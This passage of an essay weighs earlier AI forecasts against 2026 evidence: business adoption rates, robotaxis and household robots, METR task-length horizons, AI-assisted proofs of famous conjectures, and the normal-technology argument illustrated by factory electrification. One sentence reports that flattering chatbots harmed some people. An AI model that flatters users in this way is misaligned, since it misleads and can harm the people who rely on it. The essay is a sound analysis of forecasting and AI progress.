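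If an everyday technology is one that most organisations use, AI qualifies by the executives' answers but not by the Census figures. The 78% is the easiest figure to misread, because a bank with 50,000 staff adds all of them to the total even if only one team uses AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and they are not a random sample.

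Small firms and firms that do physical work are the least likely to use AI. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20.3% of firms used AI in 2025, but 52.1% of those with at least 250 workers did, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному*. Use was low in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants. The divide between industries is similar across the US, where information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead of agriculture, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD's figures leave out most of the world's population, so they probably understate how uneven adoption has been.

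### How often and how deeply

Most of this use is light. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but the executives averaged 1.5 hours a week. The median firm in Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than the $20 monthly price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. In the top 1% of firms, the median was $10,200 per employee.

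The Goldman Sachs survey shows that businesses can use AI often without integrating it deeply. Of the owners who used AI, 63% used it daily, but only 15% of all owners surveyed had fully integrated it into their core operations. A forecast that AI would become a habit by 2025 was therefore more accurate than a forecast that work would depend on it. Whether light use can still change output and profits is a separate question. Use does seem to deepen with time, though. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks as the years go by.

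### From health care to housework

The record varies across the four areas where Pew's respondents had expected large effects. In health care, a minority of providers used AI by the deadline. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from Kent Applied, reports that 18.1% of American health care and social assistance businesses used it in November 2025. By early October 2026 the share was 27.6%, slightly above the average for all businesses. The Census question covers letters and billing as well as diagnosis, so these figures cannot show whether Stowe Boyd was right about machines reading X-rays.

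Customer service departments seem to have adopted the new chatbots late. Among Ramp's customers, support teams accounted for 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June 2026, and 13.3% in October. Ramp suggests that companies may be using the models to answer customers. Customer service already used some AI in 2025, since automated phone menus and simpler chatbots are much older, but programs that could pass for a person were probably still rare at these firms.

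Transport and home maintenance require machines that act in the physical world, where the bolder forecasts did worst. One reason is that each additional user costs more to serve. A better chatbot can reach a billion people through phones they already own, but a taxi company has to buy, clean and charge each car, and rescue it when it gets stuck. Mistakes are also more serious, because a car that misjudges a junction may kill someone, while a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can often ask again.

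### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who sat on the Stanford panel, published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most have a date before which he thought the event would not happen ("no earlier than"), some have a date by which he thought it would, and a few are labelled "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. As the years pass, he marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and leaves the original wording unchanged.

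"No earlier than" dates suit a sceptic because they hold whether the event comes late or never comes. Lack of progress can prove only a "by" date wrong. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so his confidence is unclear. But his dates contradicted what the industry was promising. He collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

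Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged several more predictions before their dates because he saw no chance that the events would happen by then. The table gives his main predictions about taxis and robots.

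| Event | Earliest date, set in 2018 | State in 2026, by Brooks's account |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo, the leading service, is growing from five cities to ten |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within an area of one major US city | 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this but relies on remote human help |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None |
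| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | None |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 (and by 2040) | Very slow progress, except in suction grippers |

### Self-driving cars

The second row of the table is the most disputable. By the end of 2024, Waymo was running a taxi service in San Francisco that Brooks admits "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would not exist before 2032. He does not count this as a miss, because people help the cars remotely in situations they cannot handle. He puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but are not what their makers promised.

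Brooks is right that Waymo's cars do not drive entirely by themselves. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe, and so many arrived at once that they piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. For everyday use, however, it is enough that a member of the public can order a car with nobody at the wheel and reach their destination, and by that standard the date he predicted was about eight years too late.

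He was much closer on scale. Waymo operated in five American cities at the end of 2025, with roughly 1,800 cars according to an estimate from that August. According to the podcast episode *Are you a good driver?*, robotaxis operate in ten American cities in 2026 and in about twice as many Chinese cities. Doc Searls told Pew that probably only a few isolated places would have large numbers of self-driving cars by 2025, which was almost exactly right. Vint Cerf's forecast that self-driving cars were "very likely" was right only in that some exist. The Stanford panel expected them to be commonplace soon, and so far they are commonplace in a handful of cities.

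A bet from 2010 had stricter terms than any of these forecasts. The writer Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet him $500 that she would. According to The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), Avent would win if, by his daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person with no driving licence could get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until arrival. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody was allowed to guide it from inside or "over the air".

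Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as he reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Waymo's remote helpers might have broken the last condition even if its cars had covered the route. But Lee had also written in 2010 that he doubted consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. That broader forecast was wrong, since the bet itself counted hired taxis. He also won for reasons he had not foreseen. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but practical logistics and a long list of rare situations on the road did more to slow Waymo, according to the episode notes for Lee and Ball in *AI Summer*.

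### Household robots

Nilofer Merchant's forecast that chores would effectively stop taking up time by 2025 was wrong. Robots do vacuum many floors, and a company Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Some newer models find their way around a house very well but cannot climb even one step. Brooks points out that a four-year-old can walk through an unfamiliar, cluttered house and open doors with unfamiliar handles, and that no one has shown a robot doing the same. He is not persuaded by videos of humanoid robots dancing, because the robots have practised those moves for that particular floor.

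Robot hands are a large part of the problem. Most humanoids in demonstrations pinch objects slowly, whereas people can pick up things they cannot see and use their hips and elbows to carry several parcels at once. Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data to teach robots these skills, and that current training ignores the forces and weights in physical work. Suction grippers have improved a lot and are now better than any robot fingers at picking objects from a jumbled pile, but they are little use for dressing an elderly person.

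Brooks has a commercial interest here, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which humanoids could compete with. But people with the opposite interest have said similar things. In December 2025 the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was still trying to work out how to make one that does useful work. The Stanford panel's caution about robots has also proved more accurate than its optimism about cars.

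### What Brooks missed, and the score

Brooks says he had no idea in 2018 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were coming. He had predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers on it already existed. He counts this as correct, since ChatGPT became famous at the right time and the key paper had appeared in June 2017. This is generous, because language models are themselves deep learning. He concedes he was too optimistic in expecting conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025. The surprise he discusses most is the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, so physical technology sometimes spreads quickly once it works.

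The forecasters of 2014 were right about AI's reach, in the sense that most people in rich countries now come into contact with it and a large minority use it on purpose. They were mostly wrong about robots, apart from the more cautious among them. AI spread this widely partly because of a technology that few of them had described, a general chatbot that can write a letter, explain a diagnosis or correct a computer program. Cerf and Hal Varian came close when they forecast conversational search and devices that people talk to. OpenAI now claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, though it has not explained how it made the comparison.

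Kelly correctly predicted that people would get AI as a service over the internet. But he expected almost all of it to be specialized, and the AI product people most often use deliberately is general-purpose. His correct prediction about everyday use is therefore weak evidence that he understood where the technology was heading, and it gives little reason to trust his view that AI would stay narrow.

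## Whether AI stayed below human intelligence

The forecasters who said AI would not surpass human intelligence within ten years were right by Bostrom's standard. But many of them made this forecast because they thought AI would remain a set of specialized systems, which was a poor reason. By late 2026 the leading systems were general-purpose, and one had helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

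The most clearly dated version of the forecast comes from Etzioni's survey of March 2016, in which none of the 80 researchers who replied expected superintelligence by March 2026. The survey used Bostrom's definition, which requires an AI to far outdo the best human minds in "practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. An AI that only beats the average person, or narrowly beats the best, does not qualify. "Practically every" allows a few exceptions, so a single weakness would not disqualify an AI, but weakness across several broad kinds of work would.

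### Mathematics and scientific creativity

AI has come closest to Bostrom's standard in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. It states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

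Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A version that people could read would have been far too long. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the logic for gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is an older and much more literal kind of software than a language model.

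A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and not a slightly different one.
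- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is about the strongest evidence a theorem can have. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge says he and Claude also proved.

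The evidence about how much of the thinking Claude did is weaker. It comes mainly from Alpöge, whose employer listed on the stock market that same week. He says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. If so, Claude did work that no mathematician had managed in more than 160 years, but a person still made at least one of the important creative choices.

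James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, was "super excited" about the proof but noted that no human fully understands it yet. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196*. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

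The other claim of autumn 2026 is less certain. In September OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A computer has checked this proof too, and the philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the model "appears to have solved" the problem. As of 20 November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics. Alpöge, who had worked on related problems, was involved in a dispute over credit, and OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

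Scientific creativity also includes having good ideas about what to try, and here the evidence is less impressive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. They started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, so further gains would have been hard for anyone to find. The best two models made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. The models were older than those behind the autumn's proofs, so the test may understate what AI could do by December.

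### Software and the length of tasks

METR has also produced the best-known measurements of AI's ability to write software. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, regardless of how quickly the AI works. Lee explains that METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks that took between a few seconds and about 30 hours. The shortest include simple questions about a programming language's syntax. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours.

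METR then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half.

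| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Lee gives the first five figures. The last comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Williams puts the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

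The direction of the trend is fairly clear, but the individual figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

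The November update deals with part of this problem by adding tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. Estimates are a reasonable substitute when timing people is impractical. Lee had calculated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. But the working-week figure is probably less reliable than the four-minute figure for GPT-4, since METR could time people on a four-minute task many times.

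A week-long task also differs from a week of someone's job, so METR's horizons alone do not show that AI can replace a programmer for a week. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success. In a real workplace, people often have to find out what needs doing, the goal changes as they work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

### Reliability

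In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. A programmer who failed half their assignments would soon lose the job. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

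These two figures determine the rest of the curve. If 27 minutes corresponds to 80% and 289 minutes to 50%, then b is about 0.58, and the model would reach 95% only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less. This assumes that the logistic curve is accurate far from its midpoint, which it may not be. The calculation shows why two people can disagree about how capable the same model is. The 50% horizon is informative for a researcher who checks every result and can discard the failures, but a company that sends the results straight to customers needs something closer to the 95% figure.

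More recent models are still inconsistent. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be about 91% accurate on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). In practice, it probably gets some questions right every time and others hardly ever. Human analysts make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would also require giving them the same questions five times.

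The success rate also varies by kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Bostrom's definition doesn't include reliability, but a system that fails at a quarter of the tasks that the best people in a field do routinely is hard to call much smarter than them.

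### General wisdom, social skills and physical work

Wisdom has no accepted test, but METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who holds the normal technology view, said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand this fully.

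These are only two tasks, and the result of one depends on the opinions of one organisation's staff. Still, a system much smarter than the best human brains should be able to design at least one useful test for an organisation that specialises in designing them. The way developers train models may explain why AI is so much better at mathematics. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This works well when a computer can check an answer within seconds, as it can with a program or a formal proof. It is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to become clear, as with the choice of a research direction.

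Social skills are hard to score for a similar reason, and tests of mathematics and software barely measure them. Lee notes that real jobs often require dealing with other people, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its main plot points sensibly, an ordinary ability that these tests do not measure. Good writing depends partly on anticipating how a reader will react, and in late November 2026 thezvi still thought AIs were "remarkably bad" at it. That is one critic's opinion, and writing is only a small part of social skill. This evidence supports little more than the conclusion that nobody has shown AI to be far better than the most socially skilled people.

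AI is furthest behind in physical work. Marcus expected the strongest model of May 2026 to bring "no meaningful improvement" on physical jobs, and Brooks's record of what household robots still cannot do suggests he was right. A nurse who helps a frail patient out of bed, or a plumber who works out why an old boiler has stopped, relies on perception and judgement at least as much as on strength, so machines' failure to match them counts against AI having met Bostrom's standard of "practically every field". Failure at a task like lifting a heavy box does not, because Bostrom was defining an intellect and that task depends mainly on strength.

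### The forecast and the reasoning behind it

The literal forecast was correct. In March 2026 the best model that METR had measured could do about 12 hours' worth of programming half of the time. No system was much better than the best people at practically everything, and this was still true in December. Even the most worried forecasters put superintelligence in the future. Nobody quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) claims that it has arrived. In that article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, and Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Part of the evidence that alarmed them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted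 most of what METR had found most informative.

The reasoning was much less successful. The Stanford panel thought that engineers had to build each application of AI separately, and Kelly expected nearly all AI to consist of specialists. An early sign that this was wrong came from MMLU, a test that covers subjects as different as history, genetics, computer science and international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, although nobody had built a separate system for each subject. By 2025 the leading models had reached about 90%. The test is no longer much use, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors and a score much above 93% is almost impossible without cheating.

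Developers built a general AI system first and now make specialised systems by adapting it. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's latest products, can build spreadsheets, write investment memos, prepare legal work and program. OpenAI also offers Astra for Law, a version of the same model configured for lawyers, which scored higher than the ordinary version on a test of legal work. In 2016 the panel could reasonably expect that engineers would build specialised systems one at a time and that a general system would come much later, if at all.

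AI's abilities are still more uneven than people's, which is a good argument against saying that it has reached human level. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot design a useful test of AI hardly has general intelligence in the human sense. In December 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. But this unevenness does not show that the panel's forecast was right, because the panel claimed that engineers would have to build each application separately, not that one system would be better at some things than at others.

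Marcus suggests instead that much of the recent progress may come from connecting language models to older software, such as code interpreters and proof checkers. If so, Ng may have been partly right in 2015 when he said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The Riemann proof is consistent with this, since a model can use a proof checker to find its mistakes. But relying on these tools does not make the combined system less capable, and a forecast about what AI can do should count the tools it uses.

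Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments are about how quickly AI will improve and how powerful it will become. These arguments do not dispute the direction of change. The past ten years fit this view quite well. The sceptics of 2016 were right that superintelligence was more than ten years away, but some were wrong that nobody was on a path towards general systems.

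### The superforecasters and the mathematics olympiad

Forecasts of particular achievements are a better test of judgement than forecasts of superintelligence, because they can be proved wrong in either direction within a few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was mainly about catastrophes over the rest of the century, but it also included questions about what AI would be able to do within a few years. It brought together specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probability forecasts on many questions. Participants first gave their probabilities alone, then tried to persuade one another in teams and revised their answers.

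One question was whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Williams reports that the superforecasters gave this a 2.3% probability and that it happened in July 2025.

The Brier score is a common way of measuring how bad such a miss is. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Here the score is

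(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Someone who had forecast 50% would have scored (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. That score would have been the same if no AI had won gold, but the superforecasters would then have scored about 0.0005.

One bad score does not show that the superforecasters are bad at forecasting. If someone gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events, about one of them should happen. But the miss is more worrying because questions about AI are related. A forecaster who thinks AI improves slowly will tend to give low probabilities to many achievements, and will be wrong about many of them if AI improves quickly. The superforecasters' track record is also less reassuring than it sounds, since they earned it mostly on political and economic questions, where things usually change slowly.

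People much closer to the technology have made the same kind of mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member revised a forecast for 2026 that AI had already exceeded by February. The revised forecast was that by the end of the year, agents would probably succeed at more than half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours. That was correct if METR's November estimate, that agents can manage tasks of about a working week, is roughly right. In April, Lee calculated that if the length of task kept doubling every six or seven months, AI would manage week-long tasks in 2027. The November estimate implies that it took only a few months.

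### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known success on the other side is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. It is hard to compare with the tournament because it is a single story without a probability for each event, so it has no Brier score. There is also a selection problem, because many people have written about the future of AI and those whose stories came true are the ones still discussed. Even so, Kokotajlo published his scenario before ChatGPT existed, when it would have been easy to get the direction wrong.

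His later work has a more mixed record. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that the scenario dramatically overestimated the length of the research tasks that AI can do in practice. He finds a growing gap between its projections and data from inside OpenAI and Google. This comparison is not entirely fair, because real work is messier than the benchmark tasks that such projections are based on. But the scenario uses benchmark trends to predict when AI will take over research, so its forecast depends on those trends carrying over to real research, which so far they have only partly done.

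Older forecasts failed much more clearly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The car executives whose promises Brooks collected were also wrong. These optimists were at least as wrong as the superforecasters were about the olympiad, so the past few years alone don't show that forecasts of faster progress are always better.

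Forecasters who expected fast progress have been most accurate about tasks whose results a computer can check, and least accurate about driving, housework and open-ended work. A forecaster's record is therefore better evidence about the kinds of task it covers than about other kinds. The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is a good reason to take him seriously on the abilities of language models, but a weaker one to trust him on how soon AI will do all of a scientist's job.

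### Why ten years without superintelligence prove little

Sceptics sometimes treat the absence of superintelligence as strong support for their view. It is weak evidence for the same reason that a decade without disaster is. Suppose that in 2016 one person was certain there would be no superintelligence by 2026, and another gave this a probability of 90%. The odds between two views shift by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

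1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

An observer who had thought the two views equally likely in 2016 should now give the first about 53% and the second about 47%.

The olympiad shifted the odds much further. If a rival forecaster had given AI a 20% chance of gold by 2025, against the superforecasters' 2.3%, the result would shift the odds in the rival's favour by a factor of 0.20 / 0.023, or about 8.7. A decade without superintelligence shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.11, so it would take about twenty such decades to match this. The two results bear on somewhat different questions, one about school-level mathematics and the other about superintelligence. But a person who believes that AI improves slowly in general should lose more confidence from the olympiad than they gain from a decade without superintelligence.

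The same calculation counts much more heavily against anyone who was confident that superintelligence would arrive. A forecaster who in 2016 gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2026 gave only 10% to the outcome that occurred, so the odds shifted by a factor of ten towards a forecaster who was certain it would not arrive by then. Few people in the debate had made such a confident prediction. Bostrom's date was about 2033, and Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so neither has yet been wrong about the timing.

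## The argument that AI will change society slowly

Many sceptics accept that AI's abilities are growing quickly but expect its effects on society to arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025. They expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Their argument has four premises:

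1. AI affects society through separate stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion.
2. Each stage has its own speed limit, and progress at one stage does not remove the limits at the next.
3. Safety, regulation and the need to reorganise work make these limits strictest where mistakes are most costly.
4. Large effects, good or bad, come mainly from deploying AI and not from developing it.

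### The stages and their speed limits

Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process by which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, laws and social norms. Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation in his slides for a World Bank conference, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The table follows the slides and takes some details of the speed limits from the essay.

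| Stage | Example | How to measure it | Main speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
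| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Each stage needs its own measure because success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

The need for reliability slows innovation because a model that can do a task may not do it dependably. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Making a product dependable often takes work specific to that product, and some of that work has to happen in the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly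 developers could expand each round of trials. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of this delay: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to test a system that still has bugs.

Some of the evidence on high-stakes uses comes from a list of about 50 applications that Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile. These applications predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models are harder to check. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis made by the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on diagnoses doctors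 had made.

Apart from safety concerns, organisations may also keep old models because newer ones predict people's behaviour hardly any better. If so, the list is weak evidence of how long they would resist a technology that worked much better.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. Most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some people, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had expected soon, had not materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but wrong overall about even the direction of its effects on society, as Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion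 with one of them. His record illustrates why they treat AI's abilities and its impact separately.

They mean that society should treat AI as it treats other powerful general-purpose technologies. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They consider the prediction the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

The guide also corrects the common misreading that the essay depended on AI progress stalling. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This makes their position consistent but hard to test. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They also gave no end date for "decades"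 and no threshold for a "transformative" effect.

Some critics think "normal technology" is the wrong name even if AI does change society slowly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan in 2026, thought something on the scale of electricity still seemed "pretty abnormal". He agreed with Narayanan about the speed of change but was less sure that they agreed about its eventual scale. The argument about speed would still hold if AI completely transformed the economy by 2070.

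### Electric motors in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. For nearly forty years afterwards, electric power was "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Long belts lost energy, so heavy machines had to stand near the main shaft, as srishivananda explains in *Are we plugging the future into the past?*. Many factories had several floors because vertical shafts distributed power more efficiently than horizontal ones. Distributing power took priority over the route that materials took through the building.

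At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which was cleaner and easier to start, but they kept everything else, including the layout of the machines. According to Scherle, in *Industry & Innovation*, some owners in the early 1900s divided their factories into zones, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came when factories used many small motors and no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft. Owners could then lay out the whole floor as a production line. They also had to change how they organised work and how they hired and trained people, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

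Buteau summarises David's figures in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. In 1899, electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Factories took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to become about half electrified. Growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, then accelerated by five percentage points between 1919 and 1929. David found that this acceleration correlated with the installation of smaller "secondary" motors. That supports his explanation but does not prove it, since the fastest-growing firms may also have been the ones that could afford to rebuild.

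The gains from steam power also came slowly, arriving only after 1830, according to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cited in an article in the IMF's magazine (2025). According to the article, industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much, and the full benefits required moving workers into factories.

The need to reorganise applies to AI more than the small size of the early industries does. Office workers, doctors, lawyers and programmers can all use the same chatbot, so AI does not have to start in one small corner of the economy. But a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves every approval, meeting and job description unchanged resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor. The delay could be shorter than it was for electricity, because reorganising an office rarely means demolishing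 a building. Electrification shows that a forty-year delay is possible, but not that AI will take as long.

### Hospitals and courts

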